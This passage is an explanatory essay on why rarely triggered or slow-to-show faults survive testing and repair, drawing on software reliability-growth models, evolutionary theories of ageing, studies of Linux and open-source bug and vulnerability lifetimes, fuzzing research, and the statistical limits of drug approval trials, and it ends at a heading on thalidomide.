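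After 1,000 hours of testing, the 1,000-hour group has taken over that role, and the program fails about once every 213 hours, a tenth as often as it did after 100 hours. If all 60 faults had belonged to the 100-hour group, the same extra testing would have removed nearly all of them.

We can also write this as an integral. If the number of faults with rates between λ and λ + dλ is (*k*/λ)dλ, so that every tenfold range of rates contains equally many, the total failure rate is

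∫ λ × (*k*/λ) × e^(−λ*t*) dλ = *k*/*t*.

A program need not start with this distribution. In a well-tested program, most faults that cause failures more often than the distribution predicts will already be gone, and those that cause failures extremely rarely will almost never be found. Brady and colleagues found that Adams's records matched the distribution over several orders of magnitude.

The number of faults falls much more slowly than the failure rate. In the example, about 33 of the 60 faults remain after 100 hours of testing and about 23 after 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in testing removes about ten more, until no groups are left. Engineers already had a rule of thumb that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures. Brady and colleagues conclude that this is the best result to expect, and that reliability will usually be worse.

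Their proof that testing removes as few bugs as the tests allow uses the idea of free energy from physics. They define a similar quantity for a program and show that exponential survival minimizes it. For a program with *N* bugs left after *t* tests, this quantity equals −*N*/*t*, so it is smallest when *N* is largest.

To pass a test, programmers only have to remove the bugs that make it fail. Suppose they test a payroll program on a year of ordinary pay days. They have to fix the bugs that stop it paying people correctly on those days. If the program also miscalculates holiday pay for anyone who resigns on 29 February, it can still pass every test. The theorem describes only passive selection, since the tests neither add bugs nor hide the ones they miss. It also depends on programmers fixing only the bug behind each failure. If they search the rest of the code for similar mistakes, they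 will remove more bugs than the tests require.

A fault's discovery rate depends on how people use the product as well as on the fault itself. Brady and colleagues report that, in their experience, a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, but another tester who takes over the "tested" software often finds important bugs quite quickly. Bugs can also surface quickly when customers start using a product in a new way. For example, schoolchildren might find in an afternoon a fault that accountants would have taken ten years to find.

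Rarely used code is also no safer overall than heavily used code. If one part of a program runs a tenth as often as another, it gets a tenth of the testing, so its bugs survive ten times as long. Under the model's assumptions, the two parts eventually contribute equally to the failure rate.

### A limit on how often the remaining faults fail

A fault that remains undiscovered after a great deal of use probably doesn't cause failures often. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield used this observation to derive an upper limit on the expected failure rate. They assumed that people notice every failure and correct its cause immediately, so a fault's failure rate is also its discovery rate, λ.

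Suppose a product has been used for 10,000 hours and each fault is fixed after the first failure it causes. A fault that would cause a failure every 1,000 hours on average has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining. One that would cause a failure every million hours almost certainly remains, but it does little to make the product unreliable. The most troublesome of the three would cause a failure about every 10,000 hours, which is often enough to matter but still leaves a fair chance that it hasn't been found.

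To find the worst case exactly, multiply a fault's failure rate by its chance of surviving, which gives its expected contribution to the failure rate at time *t*:

λe^(−λ*t*).

The derivative of this with respect to λ is (1 − λ*t*)e^(−λ*t*), which is zero when λ = 1/*t*. At that point the contribution is 1/(e*t*), and no fault can contribute more. If the product started with *N* faults, its expected failure rate is therefore at most

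*N*/(e*t*).

With 100 original faults and 10,000 hours of use, the limit is 100/(2.718 × 10,000), or 0.00368 failures an hour. The mean time to failure is then at least about 272 hours, rising to at least about 2,718 hours after 100,000 hours of use. Engineers can calculate these limits without knowing how often each fault causes a failure, if they have a reasonable estimate of how many faults there were at the start.

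The limit is usually pessimistic, because a product reaches it only if all its faults have a failure rate of exactly 1/*t*. If the failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, as they roughly are in the 60-fault example, the product's true failure rate is about a quarter of the limit. Earlier research had suggested that failure rates follow a log-normal distribution, in which their logarithms form a bell curve. Bishop and Bloomfield use this distribution to derive a less pessimistic limit in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

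The limit also fits the records fairly well. In an experiment on a set of three programs with 31 known faults, most of the times between failures were longer than the minimum the limit predicts. One was far shorter because a repair had introduced a new fault, but this had little effect on later reliability. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that a faulty repair does limited damage in the long run, since the same kind of limit applies to the new fault from the day it is introduced. In field records they examined, telephone switching equipment sometimes ran more than ten times as long between failures as the predicted minimum, but its reliability fell when new sites installed it, apparently because they used it differently. Much of their evidence came from high-volume industrial systems, where the limit's assumptions are most likely to hold.

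In this model, *t* is the total use by all customers, so extra users reveal rare faults sooner. Supporters of open-source software make a similar argument about reading code. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* quotes Eric Raymond's version: "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow".

### Unreported failures and delayed harm

The limit becomes weaker when people overlook failures. Bishop and Bloomfield show that if a fault has to fail *d* times before anyone corrects it, the limit rises to *Nd*/(e*t*). Suppose people report 2 per cent of failures, so a fault fails 50 times on average before the team hears of it. The guaranteed mean time to failure after 10,000 hours then drops from 272 hours to about 5.5 hours. Ten times as much use still makes the guaranteed time ten times as long.

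More use cannot do the same for harm that appears long after the act that caused it. Neither pair of equations covers this delayed harm, but we can extend the survival model to include it. The conclusions below are deduced from the model, not measured.

Let λ now be the rate at which a fault harms people across all its users, and let *D* be a fixed delay before anyone can recognise the harm. Let *t* be calendar time since release. The team discovers the fault by time *t* only if it harmed someone before *t* − *D*. The fault is therefore certain to survive until *D*, and after that it survives with probability e^(−λ(*t* − *D*)). Repeating Bishop and Bloomfield's calculation gives a limit of

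*N*/(e(*t* − *D*)) for *t* greater than *D*.

This is the original limit, but it starts *D* later. Until then, a fault that harms a thousand people a month is as likely to survive as one that harms a single person, because nobody can yet see the harm from either.

Even a thousand times as many users would not shorten *D*. Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 each month and the harm takes 36 months to show. In a product with 10 million users, the fault will have harmed about 36,000 people by the time the first of them falls ill. Even if the company withdraws the product that day, new cases will keep appearing for another three years.

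A fixed delay is the worst case for discovery. Suppose instead that the harm can appear at any time after the act, with an equal chance each month and the same average delay of 36 months. A few victims will then fall ill early. With 10,000 users, the first case appears after about eight months on average, and with 10 million, after about a week. A thousandfold increase in users therefore shortens the wait about 33 times, which is far less than for a rare fault but still substantial. Discovery time depends most on whether there is a minimum delay before any harm can show. In the opening example, the ruined photographs had such a minimum for customers who never opened an original, but some customers might have opened one in the first month.

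Even when early cases exist, someone has to link them to the product. Kidney trouble that appears a week after a user starts a new diet product may have been developing for years. One case seldom proves that the product is responsible, and the company may need dozens before the number looks unusual.

### When a new version replaces the old one

Companies often replace a product before a delayed harm appears. Suppose a company sells a new version every year, and a fault in the product causes harm that shows after exactly three years. By the time the first victims of version 1 notice anything, the company will have retired versions 1, 2 and 3 without receiving a complaint about the fault.

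Version 4 may well contain the same fault. Brady and colleagues point out that companies develop most software packages by modifying earlier versions, partly because the packages become too complex to rewrite from scratch. They mention that Microsoft tried more than once to rewrite Word and gave up each time. If version 4 has inherited the fault, the complaints about version 1 can at least lead the company to repair it. But if someone happened to rewrite the faulty code for version 3, investigators may test version 4, find nothing wrong and dismiss the complaints. Users who have had several versions may not know which one harmed them.

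Replacement can even increase the number of slow faults if developers choose what to keep based on complaints. Suppose a product has 100 components, of which 60 are sound, 30 have a quick fault and 10 have a slow fault. After a year, users have complained about all the quick faults and none of the slow ones. If the developers then build a new 100-component product by copying, in equal proportions, the 70 components that drew no complaints, it will have about 86 sound components and 14 with a slow fault.

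The new product is better overall, with 14 faulty components instead of 40. But it has more slow faults than the old one, and more than the ten it would have had if the developers had copied components at random. This is a mild form of active selection, because the developers copy components that have drawn no complaints, whether those components are sound or just slow to fail. The effect stops after one round unless new quick faults appear, since every component in the new product has drawn no complaints. It would also be smaller if the developers replaced the 30 bad components with newly written and carefully tested ones.

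### The parallel with ageing

Natural selection also works by copying what has done well so far, and biologists have used this to explain why bodies deteriorate with age. Peter Medawar set out the argument in a lecture from the early 1950s, reprinted in *The Uniqueness of the Individual*. He asked his audience to imagine a laboratory with 1,000 test tubes, where accidents break 10 per cent each month and the steward replaces the broken ones. Old test tubes are no more fragile than new ones, but they are scarcer because they have had more chances to break. Eventually the stock contains 100 test tubes in their first month, 90 in their second, 81 in their third and so on.

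Medawar then supposed that the test tubes reproduce, and that an inherited defect makes them fall apart at a certain age. A defect that acts at one month is catastrophic. One that acts at one year is serious but not disastrous, because only about a quarter of the tubes live that long and they have already produced most of their offspring. One that acts at five years hardly matters, because fewer than one in 500 tubes lives that long. Natural selection therefore opposes a harmful mutation less strongly the later the mutation acts. Mutations keep arising, and those that do their damage late enough can spread almost unopposed.

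The accidents in the laboratory have the same effect as replacing a product every year, because in both cases most copies are gone before the late defect can appear. Medawar added that we know of some diseases only because people protect animals from ordinary dangers. Captive mice, for example, develop tumours at ages that wild mice seldom or never reach.

Hamilton (1966), in *The moulding of senescence by natural selection*, put the argument into mathematics and showed that a given change in the risk of death always matters at least as much when it comes earlier in life. Rose, Rauser and colleagues (2007), in *Hamilton's Forces of Natural Selection After Forty Years*, give his measure of how strongly selection acts on survival at age *x*:

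*s*(*x*) = Σ e^(−*ry*) *l*(*y*) *m*(*y*), added up over all ages *y* after *x*.

Here *l*(*y*) is the chance of surviving to age *y*, *m*(*y*) is the number of offspring at that age, and *r* is the population's growth rate. The sum is the reproduction that an average newborn can expect after age *x*, adjusted for population growth. It equals 1 until reproduction begins, falls throughout the reproductive years and reaches zero when they end.

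Biologists call the resulting build-up of late-acting harmful mutations "mutation accumulation". It resembles passive selection, since the mutations don't benefit their carriers at any age and persist because selection fails to remove them. It differs in that each generation can add more of them, much as developers keep adding slow faults to a product.

#### When an early benefit brings a late cost

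A harmful gene can also spread because selection favours it. Williams (1957), in *Pleiotropy, Natural Selection, and the Evolution of Senescence*, considered genes that help their carriers early in life and harm them later. (Pleiotropy means that one gene has several effects.) In his formula, a gene with two effects has an overall value of

*W* = (1 + *m*₁*p*₁)(1 + *m*₂*p*₂),

where each *m* is the size of an effect, positive or negative, and each *p* is the share of lifetime reproduction that it touches. Suppose a gene raises reproduction by 2 per cent throughout life but later cuts it by 30 per cent, at an age when only 5 per cent of expected reproduction is still to come. Then *W* = 1.02 × 0.985, or about 1.005. This is more than 1, so the gene spreads, although the late effect is fifteen times as large as the early one.

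Medawar had made a similar comparison with his test tubes. One population reproduces at 10 per cent a month and never ages. Another reproduces at 11 per cent a month, but its members burst at the age of two years. With 10 per cent breaking every month, only about 8 per cent survive to that age. The second population therefore loses about 8 per cent of its lifetime reproduction to bursting but gains 10 per cent from its faster birth rate, so it outgrows the population that never ages.

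Williams imagined a gene that hardens growing bones with calcium and later does the same to the arteries. Dujon, Asselin and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*. A variant of the APOE gene called ε4 raises the risk of heart disease and Alzheimer's disease but also raises fertility in women who carry it. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy. It corresponds to active selection, because selection for the early benefit also spreads the late harm.

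Selection still acts against the late harm. Williams argued that if the bone-hardening gene became common, selection would favour any other gene that protected the arteries. That pressure would weaken as the damage shrank, so some damage would probably remain. An engineering team is in a similar position if it adopts a change for its early benefits and then repairs the side effects it notices.

Medawar also described how selection might turn an early harm into a late one. Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system, most often began between the ages of 35 and 39 in the records he used. People who fall ill later will have more children on average, and if the age of onset is partly inherited, they will pass on the genes that delayed the disease. Selection would then push the onset towards the end of the reproductive years without removing the disease. Medawar noted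 that the disease began later in men, as his theory predicts, because men can have children for longer. This evidence was indirect, and he asked his audience to take it on trust that the age of onset was inherited.

Delaying a harm for long enough has the same effect on reproduction as removing it. This is the closest biological parallel to the strongest claim about repair on discovery. A company that judges a change only by its first month of complaints would likewise give a change that postpones a problem past that month as much credit as one that removes it.

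#### How far the parallel goes

Mutation accumulation and antagonistic pleiotropy can operate in the same species, as Rose and colleagues note. Biologists have argued for decades about which matters more, and in 2012 *Mutation Accumulation May Be a Minor Force in Shaping Life History Traits* still described this as "a major, unresolved question". Evidence of antagonistic pleiotropy in humans has been limited, but *Early menarche and childbirth accelerate aging-related outcomes and age-related diseases* adds to it. The study found that inherited genetic differences linked to a later first period or first birth were also linked to longer-lived parents and lower risks of heart disease, type 2 diabetes and late-onset Alzheimer's disease. These differences might affect health in ways other than by delaying puberty or childbirth, so the study supports a trade-off but doesn't prove it.

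Researchers also dispute how general Hamilton's result is. Baudisch (2005) showed in *Hamilton´s indicators of the force of selection* that other ways of describing a mutation's effect on survival or fertility allow the strength of selection to rise with age. Ageing may therefore not be inevitable in every species.

Unlike natural selection, engineers can look for a fault before it has harmed anyone and can reject a change because they expect trouble later. Ordinary repair also differs from the process that spreads Williams's genes, which are favored because they help early in life, even though they do harm later. Correcting a wrong formula creates no such pressure toward late harm. That pressure appears when a company tries many changes and keeps the ones with the best early results, as developers do when they train a language model on immediate ratings.

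Biologists separate the two explanations of ageing partly by checking whether a gene that is harmful late in life is also beneficial early on. Engineers can check slow faults the same way. Lead in petrol had an early benefit, which is why oil companies added it. The compression defect that ruined the photographs had none, as far as the example shows.

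## How long software defects stay hidden

If people first repair the faults that surface quickly, a program used for many years should contain mostly faults that seldom cause a failure. Edward Adams reported this in 1984, using the IBM records that fit the *k*/*t* pattern. Researchers have since used the public histories of open-source projects to measure how long individual defects lasted before someone fixed them.

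### Faults that fail once in thousands of years

Adams found that more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in thousands of years of use. Fenton and Neil (1999) note in *Software metrics* that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures, and Hatton puts that proportion at around 2 per cent.

A company with many customers will still hear about some rare faults. Suppose a fault causes one failure in 5,000 years of use. If 10,000 machines run continuously, it will cause about two failures a year, and the company can write a fix. But a customer with one machine has only a 0.2 per cent chance of encountering the fault in ten years.

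Adams asked whether such a customer should install the fix in advance. Installing fixes takes work, and a fix can introduce a new fault. If this fix has a 1 per cent chance of causing a new problem, the customer would have to run the machine for 50 years before the fix prevented as many problems as it was likely to cause. Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from removing a few troublesome faults that users find early. Once a program had accumulated some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer would do better to install most later fixes only if the faults they correct caused trouble.

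Testing can't find many of these rare faults either. According to Ladkin (2005), the best statistical testing will find faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours of operation, or about 11 years. The fault in the example causes a failure about once in 44 million hours.

The faults that testers find can also give a misleading picture of where the others are. Fenton and Neil describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system. Almost all the faults that testers found before release were in parts of the program that later had almost no failures in use. The testers may have tested those parts thoroughly, but the researchers had no figures on testing effort to confirm this.

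Adams's advice makes sense when failures happen by chance. It is much riskier for a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can exploit, because an attacker can deliberately create the rare conditions that trigger it. An attacker may need only an afternoon to trigger a fault that ordinary use would expose once in 5,000 years.

### The lifetimes of vulnerabilities

Developers usually record when they fixed a vulnerability, but seldom when they introduced it. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates the missing date for vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. These projects record every change to every line of code. For each fix, the researchers' program identified the lines that the fix had removed and certain lines next to the code it had added. It then looked up when developers had last changed those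 lines and averaged the dates. If three lines dated from 2012 and one from 2016, for example, the estimate would be 2013.

The researchers checked the method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced. Estimates for individual vulnerabilities were unreliable, and their errors had a standard deviation of about two and a half years. But most of the errors cancelled out, so the estimated average lifetime was only 117 days too long. They therefore reported averages only for groups of at least 20 vulnerabilities.

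They applied the method to more than 5,000 vulnerabilities, which had lasted 4.1 years on average. The projects varied widely:

| Project | Purpose | Average lifetime (years) | Median lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux kernel | Core of an operating system | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | Encryption | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | Programming language for websites | 7.9 | 7.3 |
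| Tcpdump | Recording network traffic | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| All 11 projects | | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve, except for the longest 2 per cent or so. They would follow the same curve if every vulnerability had the same constant rate of discovery. Alexopoulos and colleagues conclude that the vulnerabilities within a project seem about equally hard to find and that people discover them in random order. If this were true of every vulnerability, there would be no passive selection among them.

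But the curve describes only the vulnerabilities that people have found. Suppose a project starts with 100 vulnerabilities that take an average of four years to find and another 100 that take an average of 400 years. After 20 years, people will have found about 99 of the first group and 5 of the second. The lifetimes of those 104 will look almost exactly exponential, even though about 95 of the 96 vulnerabilities still in the code belong to the slow group. So the exponential curve is good evidence about vulnerabilities that people find within a decade or so, but it can't rule out a large stock of much slower ones.

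The vulnerabilities that developers fixed also got older, by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think this is probably because developers were adding vulnerabilities at least about as fast as they were removing them, while the code as a whole grew older. If developers had instead been adding fewer vulnerabilities and working through the old ones, young vulnerabilities should have become scarcer among the fixes and changed the shape of the curve, but the curve stretched without changing shape. More encouragingly, the researchers found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code. The gap was widening in some projects, including Chromium, so some of the oldest code may have few vulnerabilities left.

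### Two decades of bugs in the Linux kernel

Most bugs are not known vulnerabilities, and many surface sooner. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, analysed 125,183 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and Android phones. Kernel developers often add a "Fixes" tag to a bug fix to name the change that introduced the bug, and Qu measured the time between that change and the fix. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, but half lasted no more than 0.7 years. About 13.5 per cent lasted at least five years and 4.2 per cent at least ten. The oldest, which let a program write past the end of its allotted memory, lasted 20.7 years.

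Race conditions, which are concurrency errors that depend on exact timing, took the longest to find, averaging 5.1 years. One may appear once in a million runs and then vanish when a developer tries to reproduce it. Integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, lasted 3.9 years. Deadlocks, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, lasted only 2.2 years. Bugs also lasted longer in less common parts of the kernel. Those in the drivers for CAN bus, a type of network used in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years, compared with 1.4 years for graphics.

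Qu published the analysis on an investment firm's website, in an article that also presents a bug-finding tool Qu had built. The overall lifetimes are still fairly trustworthy, because anyone can recalculate them from public records. However, they cover only the roughly 28 per cent of fixes that have a proper tag, and these may involve more serious bugs than the rest. The figures for each type of bug are less reliable, because Qu sorted the bugs by searching for keywords in the developers' descriptions.

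Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how long different types of vulnerability lasted within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. In Linux, vulnerabilities involving simultaneous operations lasted 5.2 years on average, almost the same as Qu's race conditions, but they didn't stand out because Linux vulnerabilities of all types averaged 4.7 years. Qu's data include many ordinary bugs that developers caught quickly, which makes the race conditions look unusually long-lived.

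#### A repair that caused a 19-year leak

One of the oldest bugs in Qu's data came from a fix for another bug. In August 2006 a developer fixed a deadlock in the code that lists a computer's network connections. The kernel counts how many tasks are using each connection's record and deletes the record when the count reaches zero. The fix removed a step that lowered the count, so in one rare situation the kernel raised the count twice but lowered it only once. The count then never reached zero, and the kernel never deleted the record from memory.

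A deadlock stops the program, so people notice it. The leak used only a little memory each time, but it could eventually prevent the computer from shutting down a container, an isolated environment for running software. Developers fixed it in August 2025. To reproduce it, one of them had to run a particular test repeatedly for about 20 minutes.

This repair replaced an easily noticed fault with one that was very hard to notice. Like an access fix that grants too much, it would pass any test that checks only whether the original complaint has stopped. But it is a single case, and Qu did not compare the lifetimes of bugs introduced by repairs with those of other bugs, so we can't conclude from it that active selection is common.

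A repair can also fix only part of a fault. In January 2024, a kernel developer noticed that the code for filtering network traffic did not check whether certain lengths added up. He could not make the kernel crash but added a check anyway. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the check, and the developers fixed the code again.

### Why measured lifetimes mislead

Researchers can measure a bug's lifetime only after someone has found it, which makes recent bugs look short-lived. In Qu's data, bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and bugs introduced in 2022 lasted 0.8 years. But Qu collected the data in January 2026, when no bug from 2022 could have lasted much more than four years. The 2022 bugs that will take ten years to find are still in the kernel and missing from the average.

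The same problem can make the bugs fixed in a single year look old. Qu first examined only fixes from 2025 and got an average lifetime of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years for the full history. The 2025 fixes included some for bugs up to two decades old, which the 2008 fixes could not, because the records Qu used begin in 2005.

A simplified project shows both effects. Suppose its developers introduce 100 bugs a year. They find 90 of them almost at once and the other 10 after exactly ten years, so the true average lifetime is one year. At the end of the fifteenth year, a researcher examines all the fixes so far:

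- The bugs introduced in year 10 seem to have been very short-lived, because the developers have found only the 90 quick ones.
- The full history contains 1,350 quick bugs and 50 slow ones, which gives an average lifetime of about 0.36 years.
- The fixes from year 15 alone contain 90 quick bugs and 10 slow ones, which gives an average of one year.

In this project, the single year gives the right answer and the full history gives one that is too low. But a single year can also give an answer that is too high. At the end of year 15, the project still contains 100 slow bugs. If a new tool uncovered 50 of them in year 16, the average age of that year's fixes would rise sharply, even though bugs had not become harder to find.

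Something similar may have happened in the kernel. Networking bugs fixed in 2025 had lasted 5.2 years on average, compared with 2.9 years over the full history, and Qu thinks developers were clearing a backlog. Graphics bugs averaged 1.4 years in both. The overall averages of 2.1 and 2.8 years both leave out bugs that nobody has found, so neither is the true average lifetime of a kernel bug.

Qu suggests that a fairer comparison is the share of bugs found within a year, which rose from zero for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69 per cent for those introduced in 2022. Better tools probably did speed up discovery, but the figures exaggerate the change. Developers probably found some of the 2010 bugs within a year but seldom used the tag at the time, so those fixes are missing from the data. The 69 per cent will also fall as more bugs from 2022 are found. For example, if developers have found 500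 bugs within a year and 225 later, the share is 69 per cent, but it will drop to 50 per cent if they find another 275.

### What keeps a bug from its finder

Sometimes a bug stays hidden for years because nobody could have found it with the tools they were using. Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian studied this in *SyzRetrospector* with Syzbot, a Google fuzzer that has tested the Linux kernel continuously since 2017. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Syzbot has reported more than 6,700 bugs, a quarter of which took over two years to find.

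The researchers took 695 of these bugs and rebuilt the versions of the kernel and the fuzzer that Google had used on earlier dates. They tested one date after another to work out when Syzbot could first have found each bug. They then divided the delay into the time when the fuzzer could not have found the bug and the time when it could have but hadn't yet. For about 68 per cent of the bugs, there was some time when the fuzzer could not have found them, and for 40 per cent this lasted more than 258 days. These figures exclude any time before Syzbot existed. The researchers checked 50 of their results by hand, and 45 were correct.

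Bugs came within reach for several reasons:

- **Another change to the kernel (23 per cent of bugs).** From February 2015, certain faulty requests to a USB device failed without causing a crash. In May 2021 a developer added a warning for such requests, and Syzbot found the bug two days later.
- **A new or corrected description of the kernel's functions (21 per cent).** Syzbot relies on people to describe the functions it can test. A memory leak in one file system dated from 2014, but Syzbot had no description of that file system until September 2020. It found the leak 57 days after getting one.
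- **The repair of another bug (14 per cent).** A crash can stop the fuzzer before it reaches a second bug further on. Developers fixed one such crash in May 2021, and Syzbot found the bug behind it in August.
- **A change to the fuzzer itself (10.5 per cent).** For example, one change set up a small virtual network that the fuzzer was unlikely to create by chance.

Most of the remaining bugs had been within reach from the start.

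More computing power shortens only part of the delay. In a small experiment, the fuzzer found three quarters of the bugs within 44 hours on 5 virtual machines and within 12 hours on 20. But extra machines don't help it test a file system that nobody has described for it. The time a bug spends out of the fuzzer's reach is like the minimum delay before a harm can show, which extra users cannot shorten.

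These delays have fallen. Syzbot had been able to reach 28 per cent of the bugs it found in 2020 from the start, and by 2023 the share was 53 per cent. Bursey and colleagues take this as a sign that Syzbot has already found most of the bugs it can currently reach. They also note that people have been adding descriptions more slowly since 2021, so fewer old bugs have come within reach. Of the 30 recently published kernel vulnerabilities they examined, 13 were out of Syzbot's reach. The average delay can therefore fall partly because the bugs that take longest to find have stopped appearing in the figures.

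The true delays are probably longer than the study suggests. The researchers started with 1,407 bugs and left out about half, mostly because they could not reproduce them quickly enough. Many of the excluded bugs were race conditions, the type that lasted longest in Qu's data.

Alexopoulos and colleagues expected the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities in Linux to rise briefly as fuzzers found old ones, then fall. They saw neither the rise nor the fall. One reason may be that fuzzers keep reaching new areas of code. A researcher who tested the kernel's USB code reported one batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. Fuzzing USB drivers uncovered two of the oldest vulnerabilities in the study, each more than 13 years old.

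### Evidence that old software gets safer

A program can become much safer even as its remaining faults grow older. Ozment and Schechter tested this in 2006 by examining vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2005 in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers particularly emphasized security. They concluded that it was becoming more secure with age.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. They collected 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox and worked out which releases contained each one. The number of vulnerabilities per line of code fell in almost every new release of OpenBSD and followed a similar trend in Firefox.

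The improvement came mainly from finding and fixing vulnerabilities in code inherited from earlier releases, as we would expect if repair on discovery works. The developers did not seem to be writing safer code, since the density of vulnerabilities in newly added code rose and fell without a clear trend.

Part of the fall comes from the same problem that distorts measured lifetimes. In the simplified project above, the code always contains 100 slow bugs from the end of year 10 onwards. But a researcher working at the end of year 15 can count only the ones that developers have found by then. That is 50 of the 100 bugs present at the end of year 10, but only 10 of the 100 present at the end of year 14. The project would seem to have become five times safer in those four years, even though the number of slow bugs had not changed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the latest releases may contain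 more vulnerabilities than their figures show.

This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement in OpenBSD. Of the 263 vulnerabilities, 114 were discovered after the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. People had at least 15 more years to find whatever was hidden in the early releases, and the downward trend in those releases persisted. The trend in Firefox is less certain because it covers a shorter and more recent period. In both cases, density can also fall because the program grows, even if the number of vulnerabilities stays the same.

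Shi and colleagues report much shorter lifetimes than Alexopoulos and colleagues. The median for Firefox vulnerabilities in their data was 308 days, whereas the median in the other study was about three years. The main reason is probably how they chose the date each vulnerability began. When the lines involved in a fix came from different dates, Shi and colleagues used the latest in their main estimate. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested a similar rule and found that it underestimated lifetimes by almost a year on average. Shi and colleagues also dated no Firefox vulnerability earlier than March 2011, even if the faulty code was older.

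Even by this cautious measure, a tenth of OpenBSD's vulnerabilities lasted more than seven years. OpenBSD's developers also audited the entire code by hand, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, pays outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. The improvement is therefore good evidence that finding and fixing faults makes software safer, but weaker evidence about what would happen if developers fixed only the faults that had already caused trouble.

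### Old code and AI audits

In 2026, security researchers began finding serious flaws in widely used software with the help of AI models. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, which runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had reported both after audits that used models from OpenAI and Google, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

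By then, PHP had been heavily used for years and had hundreds of published vulnerabilities. The discovery shows that this use and repair had left critical flaws for a new method to find, but not that the flaws were old. Earlier vulnerabilities in PHP had lasted 7.9 years on average, which makes an old flaw plausible, but developers also add new ones all the time. We need to know when each flaw entered the code to tell whether an audit has reached the slow-to-surface faults that earlier repairs left behind.

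Qu's tool, VulnBERT, suggests that some old bugs might have been visible from the start. It combines a language model trained on code with 51 hand-written warning signs to estimate whether a change introduces a bug. It gave the 2006 deadlock repair a 72 per cent risk. One of the warning signs was that the new code raised the count of tasks using a record without lowering it again, which was visible in the code before the memory filled up. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tool was trained on changes made up to 2023, which may have included this one, already marked as faulty.

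An AI audit can find a fault that would almost never cause a failure in ordinary use, because it examines the code instead of waiting for a failure. If such audits keep finding flaws that are ten or twenty years old, there must have been more slow faults than the falling number of reports suggested. That would support the claim that slow faults come to make up most of the faults that remain. The stronger claim that repairs create slow faults would also require evidence that old flaws come from earlier repairs more often than chance would predict.

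## How long harms from medicines take to surface

Nobody can inspect a drug's molecule and list the harms it will cause. Animal tests give some warning, but most of the evidence has to come from people who take the drug, first in trials and later in ordinary use. Medicine also has unusually good records of when a drug went on sale, when someone first reported a harm and when the drug left the market.

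### What approval trials miss

A trial can miss a harm because too few people took part. If a drug causes liver failure in a share *p* of patients and *n* patients take it, the chance that none of them has liver failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Statisticians usually rule out a rate if it would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no cases. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the highest rate they can't rule out is

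*p* = 3/*n*.

The rule of three estimates how common a harm could be when a study finds no cases of it. Medical journals first discussed the rule in 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of 3,000 patients has liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million users would have about 1,000 cases.

Most drugs go on sale after smaller trials than that. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 200 medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Companies had given the median medicine to 1,708 people before approval, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect up to about 1 in 570 people. For medicines that treat rare diseases, the median was 438 people, which raises that limit to about 1 in 146.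 British trials in the late 1980s had a median of 1,480 people, almost as many as the overall EU median.

A trial can't reveal a harm that begins after it ends, however many patients it enrols. According to The Hospitalist, most of the main trials behind drug approvals in the United States enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

Under the international guideline, companies should follow 300 to 600 patients for six months and 100 for a year. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), the American edition, justifies the six-month figure with evidence that most reactions begin in the first few months of treatment, though it acknowledges that the evidence is incomplete. Some of the pattern may come from the trials, because researchers who watch patients for only a few months cannot record reactions that begin later. Among the 84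 medicines for long-term use in the European study, about 80 per cent met the guideline's one-year minimum, but companies had tested 58 per cent on fewer than 1,000 people for a year.

Even a large, long trial can miss a harm if the drug causes an illness that is already common. Suppose a trial has 3,000 people on a drug and 3,000 on a placebo, and 1 per cent of each group would have a heart attack anyway. That is about 30 heart attacks in each group. If the drug causes a heart attack in 1 user in 1,000, it adds about three more, and chance alone will often produce a bigger difference.

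Duijnhoven and colleagues calculated that a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to detect a doubling in the risk of an illness that normally affects 1 person in 1,000. Detecting a tenfold increase takes only about 1,060 in each group. In 2007, a pooled analysis of earlier trials linked the diabetes drug rosiglitazone to about 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack. A single trial would have needed about 60,000 people to confirm this.

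### Thalidomide

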